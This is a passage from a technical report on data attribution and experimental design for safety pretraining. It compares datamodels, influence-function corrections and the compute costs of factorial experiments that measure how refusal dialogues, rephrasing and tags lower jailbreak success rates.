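Datamodels use retrained models instead of gradients. A researcher divides the training data into d groups, trains a model on each of many random subsets of the groups, and records the outcome. The simplest datamodel is a linear regression:

v(z) = θ<sub>0</sub> + θ<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + ⋯ + θ<sub>d</sub>z<sub>d</sub>.

Here v is the predicted outcome, z<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the subset includes group j and 0 if it doesn't, and θ<sub>j</sub> is group j's contribution. No gradients are necessary, so v can be the ASR itself, measured after post-training and benign fine-tuning.

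If the groups are rephrased pages, refusal dialogues, moral education text and tagged text, each random subset is a configuration, and the datamodel is a randomized factorial experiment. Fitting the linear datamodel to the earlier two-by-two example of rephrasing (z<sub>1</sub>) and refusals (z<sub>2</sub>), with ASRs of 40%, 30%, 28% and 24%, gives

v = 38.5 − 7z<sub>1</sub> − 9z<sub>2</sub>.

The coefficients are the main effects. The predictions are 38.5%, 31.5%, 29.5% and 22.5%, each off by 1.5 points because the equation has no interaction term. With only a few groups, a developer should use a designed set of configurations, since random subsets may include the same two groups together too often.

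Random subsets become more useful when a developer wants to know which parts of an intervention matter, for example by splitting the refusal dialogues into 20 topics. Listing all million or so combinations is then pointless, and the regression needs only somewhat more runs than topics. But the estimates are noisy. With 96 runs and the run-to-run standard deviation of 3.44 points that Chang and colleagues measured, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.7 points. If refusals lower ASR by 9 points and the 20 topics contribute equally, each topic lowers it by only 0.45 points. The experiment could detect one or two topics that account for most of the reduction, but it couldn't rank the rest.

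### When contributions do not add up

A linear datamodel gives each group of documents a fixed contribution, and summing influence scores does the same for individual documents. Both are wrong when documents repeat each other. If two refusal dialogues are nearly identical, either one may look valuable, but including both is little better than including one.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction to the usual sum. Let u<sub>a</sub> = H<sup>−1</sup>∇L(a, θ) describe the parameter shift associated with document a, and let H<sub>f</sub> be the curvature of the outcome. In their approximation, the joint effect of adding documents a and b differs from the sum of their separate effects by

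κ(a, b)/N², where κ(a, b) = u<sub>a</sub>ᵀ H<sub>f</sub> u<sub>b</sub>.

This is the same difference of differences as an interaction in a factorial experiment. The outcome here is a loss, so lower is better, and a positive κ means the documents overlap. That typically happens when they push the parameters in similar directions.

The team tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and model, all small enough to retrain the model without each group of examples. They chose groups of similar examples because sums of scores tend to fail on them. The corrected estimates matched the true effects better in all six combinations, and the rank correlation rose by up to 0.67.

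They also selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, separately for each of seven tasks.

| Selection | Average over seven tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with the correction | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Picking the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than picking at random. In smaller experiments on images, the examples picked this way came from only a few categories, which suggests that redundancy was the reason here too. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring refusal dialogues could end up with thousands of versions of the same conversation.

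The correction still assumes that the parameter shifts themselves are additive, so it would probably miss cases where one kind of text changes what the model learns from another. In Minder and colleagues' study, harmful documents seemed to change what the model learned from reflections.

Datamodels can include such interactions as additional terms, but the number of terms grows quickly. With 24 groups there are 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, and all possible interactions together need more than 16 million coefficients. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, reduce the number by writing the outcome as a combination of a few products. The earlier example in which ASR is 40% with no components and 20% with one or more shows why this can work:

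ASR = 20 + 20(1 − z<sub>1</sub>)(1 − z<sub>2</sub>)(1 − z<sub>3</sub>)(1 − z<sub>4</sub>).

Expanding this expression produces every interaction among the four components, including the four-way one, but a constant and one product describe it completely. More interchangeable components would only add factors to the product.

Heidari and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that had to combine three relations to answer a question. Several of the 24 data groups taught the same relation, so some groups were redundant and others were useful only together. The researchers fitted each datamodel to the results from 1,024 subsets of the groups, 0.006% of those possible, and used it to predict the results for other subsets. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average, the error was 0.669 for the linear datamodel, 0.348 with pairwise interactions, and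 0.071 for the best tensor network.

They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. The advantage was smaller when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new results and a single tensor network explained 67%, though the results varied a good deal between repeats. On news classification, the simpler nonlinear models did better at most numbers of training subsets. For four or five safety interventions, a full factorial experiment measures every interaction directly, so a tensor network is unnecessary. Tensor networks are more promising for studying dozens of topics within an intervention, if a developer can run hundreds of short branches.

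### Finding candidates and testing them

For now, attribution is most useful for suggesting which parts of an intervention to keep or change, after an experiment has shown that the intervention works. In a small study, Habibi and colleagues scored 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals and half helpful answers, and looked for those whose main effect was on something other than what they were meant to teach. In the best case, retraining without those examples raised accuracy by 4.5 points over training on all 200.

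Suppose a developer wants to halve the refusal dialogues because the model refuses too many harmless requests. The developer could score each dialogue for its influence on refusals of harmful requests and on refusals of harmless ones, then keep those that score high on the first and low on the second. To test the selection, the developer trains branches on the chosen half, on a random half and on all the dialogues, with neutral text filling the gap in the first two. The random half is essential because if it does as well as the chosen half, the scores did not improve the selection, and the developer has learned only that half the dialogues are enough. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two halves could take about ten runs of each, so only large differences are worth looking for.

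Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should have a much larger role and steer pretraining by revealing which properties make text useful or harmful. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. But if researchers can explain the ranking, for instance by finding that toxicity comes from dense clusters of certain tokens, they can turn the explanation into a filter that takes little compute and use it on other corpora. Attribution might also reveal opposite effects within a broad category such as "web text" that would cancel out in an experiment on the whole category.

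They agree that any such explanation needs a test with changed training data, so the dispute is over whether attribution produces better candidates than methods that use less compute. They report no new experiments, but they say their position fails if criteria derived from attribution don't beat selection by perplexity or by classifiers on new corpora at equal total compute, including the compute spent on finding the criteria.

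IF-Guide is their main worked example, and it hasn't passed this test. As they acknowledge, Coalson and colleagues applied the selected tokens to different models but always on the same corpus, and nobody has shown that the method beats a low-compute token classifier once the compute for scoring is counted. The *DATE-LM* results favor classifiers, which separated harmful text from refusals far better than gradient methods did and matched them at choosing pretraining data with much less compute. A developer who wants to find harmful documents should therefore start with a classifier, and try attribution when the cause of a behavior isn't obvious from reading the text.

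## What each method costs and how to choose

Pretraining is the main cost of almost every method described so far, and a developer can estimate it in advance from the model's size and the amount of training text. The estimates here are for models like those in *Safety Pretraining*, which have 1.7 billion parameters and are trained on 600 billion tokens.

### The cost of one run

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of them go into predicting the next token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights. *UberWeb* (2026) calls this rule the standard approximation, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) credits it to Kaplan and colleagues (2020). One run therefore takes

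6 × (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 6.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

An H100 processor can do at most 989 trillion operations per second in the number format most training uses. At 40% of that peak, a typical rate for training, it does 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per hour, so one run takes about 4,300 H100-hours.

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of completed rentals, and the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those prices, one run costs $12,000 to $15,000. The composite index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is $2.82 an hour. At the higher price per operation assumed in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the same run would cost about $21,000.

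Published figures show roughly how far off the rule can be. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 GPU-hours. *Register Always Matters* (2025) used AMD processors and counted each half of a processor as one GPU. The table gives the rule's estimates for these and other experiments, assuming each ran at 40% of its hardware's peak speed.

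| Experiment | Parameters and tokens | Estimated GPU-hours | Actual GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, larger models | 3 billion, 500 billion | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| Minder and colleagues, smaller models | 1.7 billion, 100 billion | 720 | 790 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion, 550 billion | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion, 210 billion | 19,600 | 15,300 |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 billion, 100 billion | 420 | 745 |
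| *Register Always Matters* | 1.7 billion, 100 billion | 3,700 | 10,800 |

On Nvidia hardware, the estimates are accurate to within a factor of two. Most of the error comes from assuming that training runs at 40% of peak speed, since Chang and colleagues' reruns reached only about 23%. A developer should time a few hundred training steps on the actual hardware before setting a budget.

### The methods compared

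| Method | Runs | H100-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise series of six models | 6 | 26,000 | $71,000–91,000 |
| Half design, eight configurations | 8 | 34,000 | $94,000–121,000 |
| Twelve configurations, two runs each | 24 | 103,000 | $282,000–364,000 |
| The same 24 models as branches from two trunks | 4.2 | 18,000 | $49,000–64,000 |
| Gradient attribution over the whole corpus | At least 1 extra | At least 4,300 | At least $12,000–15,000 |
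| Datamodel, 96 subsets | 96 | 412,000 | $1.1–1.5 million |
| The same datamodel as branches from two trunks | 11.4 | 49,000 | $134,000–173,000 |

The half design takes eight runs, a third more compute than the six-run stepwise series, but it halves the standard error of each component's effect, from 4.9 points to 2.4. If there is money for six runs, it is therefore worth trying to fund eight. The standard errors here and below assume a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.44 points, taken from Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests.

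In the branched version, two trunks cover the first 90% of the tokens and 24 branches cover the last 10%. The trunks take as much compute as 1.8 full runs, and the branches take another 2.4.

Gradient attribution takes at least as much compute as an extra training run, because calculating a gradient for every document takes the same six operations per parameter per token as training. It can take far more. At the rate Coalson and colleagues reported for a 1-billion-parameter model, scoring 600 billion tokens would take 87,000 H100-hours, or about as much as twenty training runs. With their smallest model and some shortcuts, it would take 4,500 H100-hours.

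Estimating the curvature from a sample adds little computation, since two passes over 1% of the corpus would take under 100 hours. Storage is a bigger problem. The corpus has 600 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each, and storing all their gradients at two bytes per number would take about two million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers reduces this to about five terabytes. The developer can also calculate each document's score immediately and discard the gradient, but then every new outcome requires another pass over the corpus.

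A datamodel needs one training run per subset, which is rarely practical without branches. Checking attribution scores by retraining takes just as much compute. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate checks take hundreds of retrained models. To limit the compute for their own pretraining test, they continue training from a checkpoint for only 200 steps.

### Costs besides pretraining

Reading or generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes, because the model's weights don't change. But the models that score and rewrite a corpus are often larger than the one being trained.

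Maini and colleagues used two classifiers, one of which was a 7-billion-parameter language model. If that model processed all 600 billion tokens, it needed 8.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or 5,900 H100-hours, which is more than a pretraining run. A 140-million-parameter classifier would need about 120 H100-hours for the same tokens.

Writing 100 billion tokens of rephrased text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. At 40% of peak speed, that would take 1,100 H100-hours. But generation is often less efficient than training because the model produces text one token at a time. At 10% of peak, it would take 4,500 H100-hours.

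The developer pays for scoring and rewriting the text only once, however many models use it. This work adds 7% to 10% to the cost of the 24-run experiment, but it could more than double the cost of a single run.

Development can use more compute than the final product. *It's All Training* (2026), a project that trained models entirely on synthetic text, used 16,044 H100-hours. Two-thirds of that went into generating text and less than a third into training. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 hours, and the rest was exploratory work.

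Labeling can also take a large share of the compute. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe training data for image generators, labeling the training images took about 370 GPU-hours and the first 21 training runs took about 2,580. For 11 later control runs, the researchers relabeled the images with three more classifiers and labeled a second image collection. This labeling took about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 1,000 for the training.

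Post-training and testing usually take much less compute. Chang and colleagues spent 30 hours post-training a 1-billion-parameter model, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model would probably take about 50 hours, and 24 of them about 1,200. Their full test collects about 125,000 answers per model. At the speeds measured in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), a model of this size can generate that many short answers in about three A100-hours.

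Testing becomes expensive when repeated many times. The same study sampled so many answers to each mathematics problem that generating them took at least 81,000 A100-hours and cost more than $112,000. Madaan and colleagues' set of 13 benchmarks took 28 GPU-hours per model, so running it on all 210 of their saved checkpoints would take about 5,900 GPU-hours. For a data experiment, researchers only need to test the final model at each stage of post-training.

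### With no training budget

A developer who can't pretrain models can still test ones that others have released. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studied social bias this way, using ten Pythia models that differ only in seed and 25 DataDecide models that differ in data recipe. It used only one of the three DataDecide models available for each recipe, so its differences between recipes include chance variation.

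For safety data, a developer can start with the four SafeLM checkpoints that cover every combination of tags on or off and refusal dialogues on or off. The developer fine-tunes each assistant on GSM8K, which takes well under an hour, then measures ASR and over-refusal with ordinary sampling. The next models to test are the one trained on raw data and the one trained on raw data with tags. Testing all of these should take less than 50 GPU-hours and cost under $200. Giving the available base models identical post-training would take about 50 more hours per model.

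| Effect on ASR | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Refusal dialogues, with or without tags | 4.9 |
| Refusal dialogues, averaged over both | 3.4 |
| Change in the effect of refusal dialogues when tags are added | 6.9 |
| Tags on the raw corpus | 4.9 |
| SafeBeam compared with a search that ignores tags, on one model | About 1 |

The last comparison is precise because both searches use the same trained model, so variation between training runs doesn't affect it. The 1-point figure assumes about 2,000 requests, and the result applies only to that checkpoint.

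The developer should also check the 3.44-point figure, since all the other rows depend on it. Chang and colleagues released the weights of their post-trained models and the judge's label for every request. Reanalyzing the labels takes no GPU time. Fine-tuning a dozen of the models on GSM8K and retesting them would show how much ASR varies between runs at the stage where the *Safety Pretraining* models differed most.

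This plan can detect only large effects. A single comparison between two checkpoints has a 90% chance of finding a true difference of 16 points, but it would usually miss a difference of 5 points. The plan also can't show whether filtering is necessary or how much moral education text contributes on its own.

### With about five runs

Five runs take about 21,500 H100-hours and cost $59,000 to $76,000. Training five full-length models would be a poor use of that budget, because a two-by-two experiment would use four of them and measure each main effect with a standard error of 3.4 points. The branched version of the twelve-configuration experiment fits the same budget. The developer can stop at each stage.

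1. Test the released checkpoints, as in the plan without a training budget.
2. Train one trunk on 540 billion tokens of the raw corpus and save the optimizer state. Add two branches, one with no interventions and one with tags, rephrased pages and refusal dialogues. This takes 1.1 runs.
3. Do the same with a second trunk and a new seed, which brings the total to 2.2 runs. If the full recipe hardly lowers ASR on either trunk, there is little point in dividing up its effect, and the developer can stop here.
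4. Train the other ten configurations on both trunks, for a total of 4.2 runs.
5. Give all 24 models the same post-training and GSM8K fine-tuning, then test them.

Post-training adds about 0.3 of a run. Scoring and rewriting text adds roughly another 0.2, because the branches cover only 60 billion tokens and the developer needs to process only a tenth as much text. The remaining 0.3 of a run is enough to replace a few failed branches.

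The standard error is harder to estimate for branches than for separate runs. For the main effect of rephrasing, it is 0.9 points if branches of one trunk differ only as much as Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds do, and 1.4 points if they differ as much as separate runs. Branches probably differ much less than separate runs, at least in general ability. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained three branches of one 1.6-billion-parameter model on separate sets of data for the last 10% of training, and their average benchmark scores were 55.5%, 55.6% and 55.7%.

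Differences between trunks add to this error. If the effect of rephrasing has a standard deviation of 3 points between trunks, averaging over two trunks leaves a standard error of 3/√2 = 2.1 points. Combining this with the error from the branches gives a total of 2.3 to 2.5 points. An interaction between rephrasing and refusals would have a standard error of 1.7 to 2.8 points, before adding its own variation between trunks.

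This plan can't show the effect of starting the interventions at the beginning of pretraining. If the developer mainly wants to know whether to filter the corpus, small models are a better use of the money. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, takes about 535 hours to train. A full factorial experiment with four on/off factors, run twice, would need 32 such models, or four run-equivalents.

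Its main effects would have a standard error of 1.2 points if small models varied as little as larger ones. In Chang and colleagues' tests, however, 300-million-parameter models varied about twice as much as 1-billion-parameter ones, so 2.4 points is a more cautious estimate. The experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) covered models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on a similar budget, just over 20,000 H200-hours in total.

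### With about thirty runs

Thirty runs take about 129,000 H100-hours and cost $353,000 to $455,000. That is enough to train each of the twelve configurations twice from scratch and pay for everything else.

The developer first scores the corpus and generates the rewritten text, which together take as much compute as two to two and a half training runs. The developer then trains each of the twelve configurations once, and later trains all twelve again with new seeds.

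| Estimate | Standard error after 12 runs | After 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of rephrasing, averaged over everything else | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Effect of tags compared with unmarked harmful text | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Change in the effect of rephrasing when refusals are added | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The second set of runs doesn't have to repeat the first exactly. If the first twelve runs clearly show that harmful text shouldn't stay in the corpus unmarked, the developer can spread the next twelve over the other eight configurations. This would lower the standard error for the effect of rephrasing within those eight from 1.7 points to 1.5. But a comparison based on the first twelve runs has a standard error of 2.4 points and can mislead, so this is worth doing only if the difference is large or the developer already had other reasons to rule out unmarked text.

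Many researchers would rather use the second set of runs for something else. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, used one seed per configuration and put the compute into tuning the training settings instead. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compromised by training most configurations once and using three seeds only for the comparison that mattered most to its conclusions. Most results held up, but one measure improved with two of the seeds and got slightly worse with the third. For a factorial experiment on safety data, repeating everything is better because every run contributes to every main effect.

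Adding two runs of a control with neutral synthetic text brings the total to between 28 and 30 runs, including the compute for writing that text. The difference between this control and the configuration with rephrasing, refusals and no harmful originals has a standard error of 3.4 points. The control can therefore show whether synthetic text in general explains most of the benefit only if the benefit is large.

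The main unknown is whether the results apply to a production model. According to *UberWeb*, Qwen3-1.7B is the same size as these models but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, sixty times as many. *Apertus* (2025) reports using about 6 million GPU-hours to train a 70-billion-parameter model. The thirty-run plan would take about 2% of that, so a developer of large models would easily have enough compute for it and could also repeat a few configurations at a larger size.

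### When to stop

More runs are worth paying for only if their results could change the recipe. Before training, the developer should decide the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose rephrasing is worth keeping only if it lowers ASR by at least 3 points. The table shows three possible results and what the developer should do for each.

| Estimated effect of rephrasing | 95% interval | Decision |
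|---|---|---|
| −8 points after 12 runs | −12 to −4 | Keep it and stop |
| 0 points after 12 runs | −4 to +4 | Undecided |
| 0 points after 24 runs | −2.7 to +2.7 | Drop it and stop |

In the undecided case, the developer should compare the cost of resolving the question with the value of the answer. Another twelve runs would cost $141,000 to $182,000, while dropping the rephrased text would save 1,100 to 4,500 hours of generation, or $3,000 to $16,000. For a single 1.7-billion-parameter model, keeping the rephrasing without resolving the question would be much cheaper, unless the rephrasing also causes over-refusal.

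The developer would have to generate 2.5 trillion tokens for a 15-trillion-token corpus with the same share of rephrased text. That takes 28,000 to 112,000 hours, and the twelve runs take about 52,000, so the experiment could save more hours than it uses.

Some effects are too expensive to measure. A 90% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 220 runs and cost $2.6 million to $3.3 million. It is better to choose a recipe that works acceptably whether or not the interaction exists.

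Checking the results halfway also raises the chance of a false positive. If an intervention has no effect, a developer who tests at the usual 5% significance level after 12 runs and again after 24 will find a significant effect about 8% of the time. Requiring an effect of at least 2.18 standard errors at both checks, instead of 1.96, brings this back to 5%.
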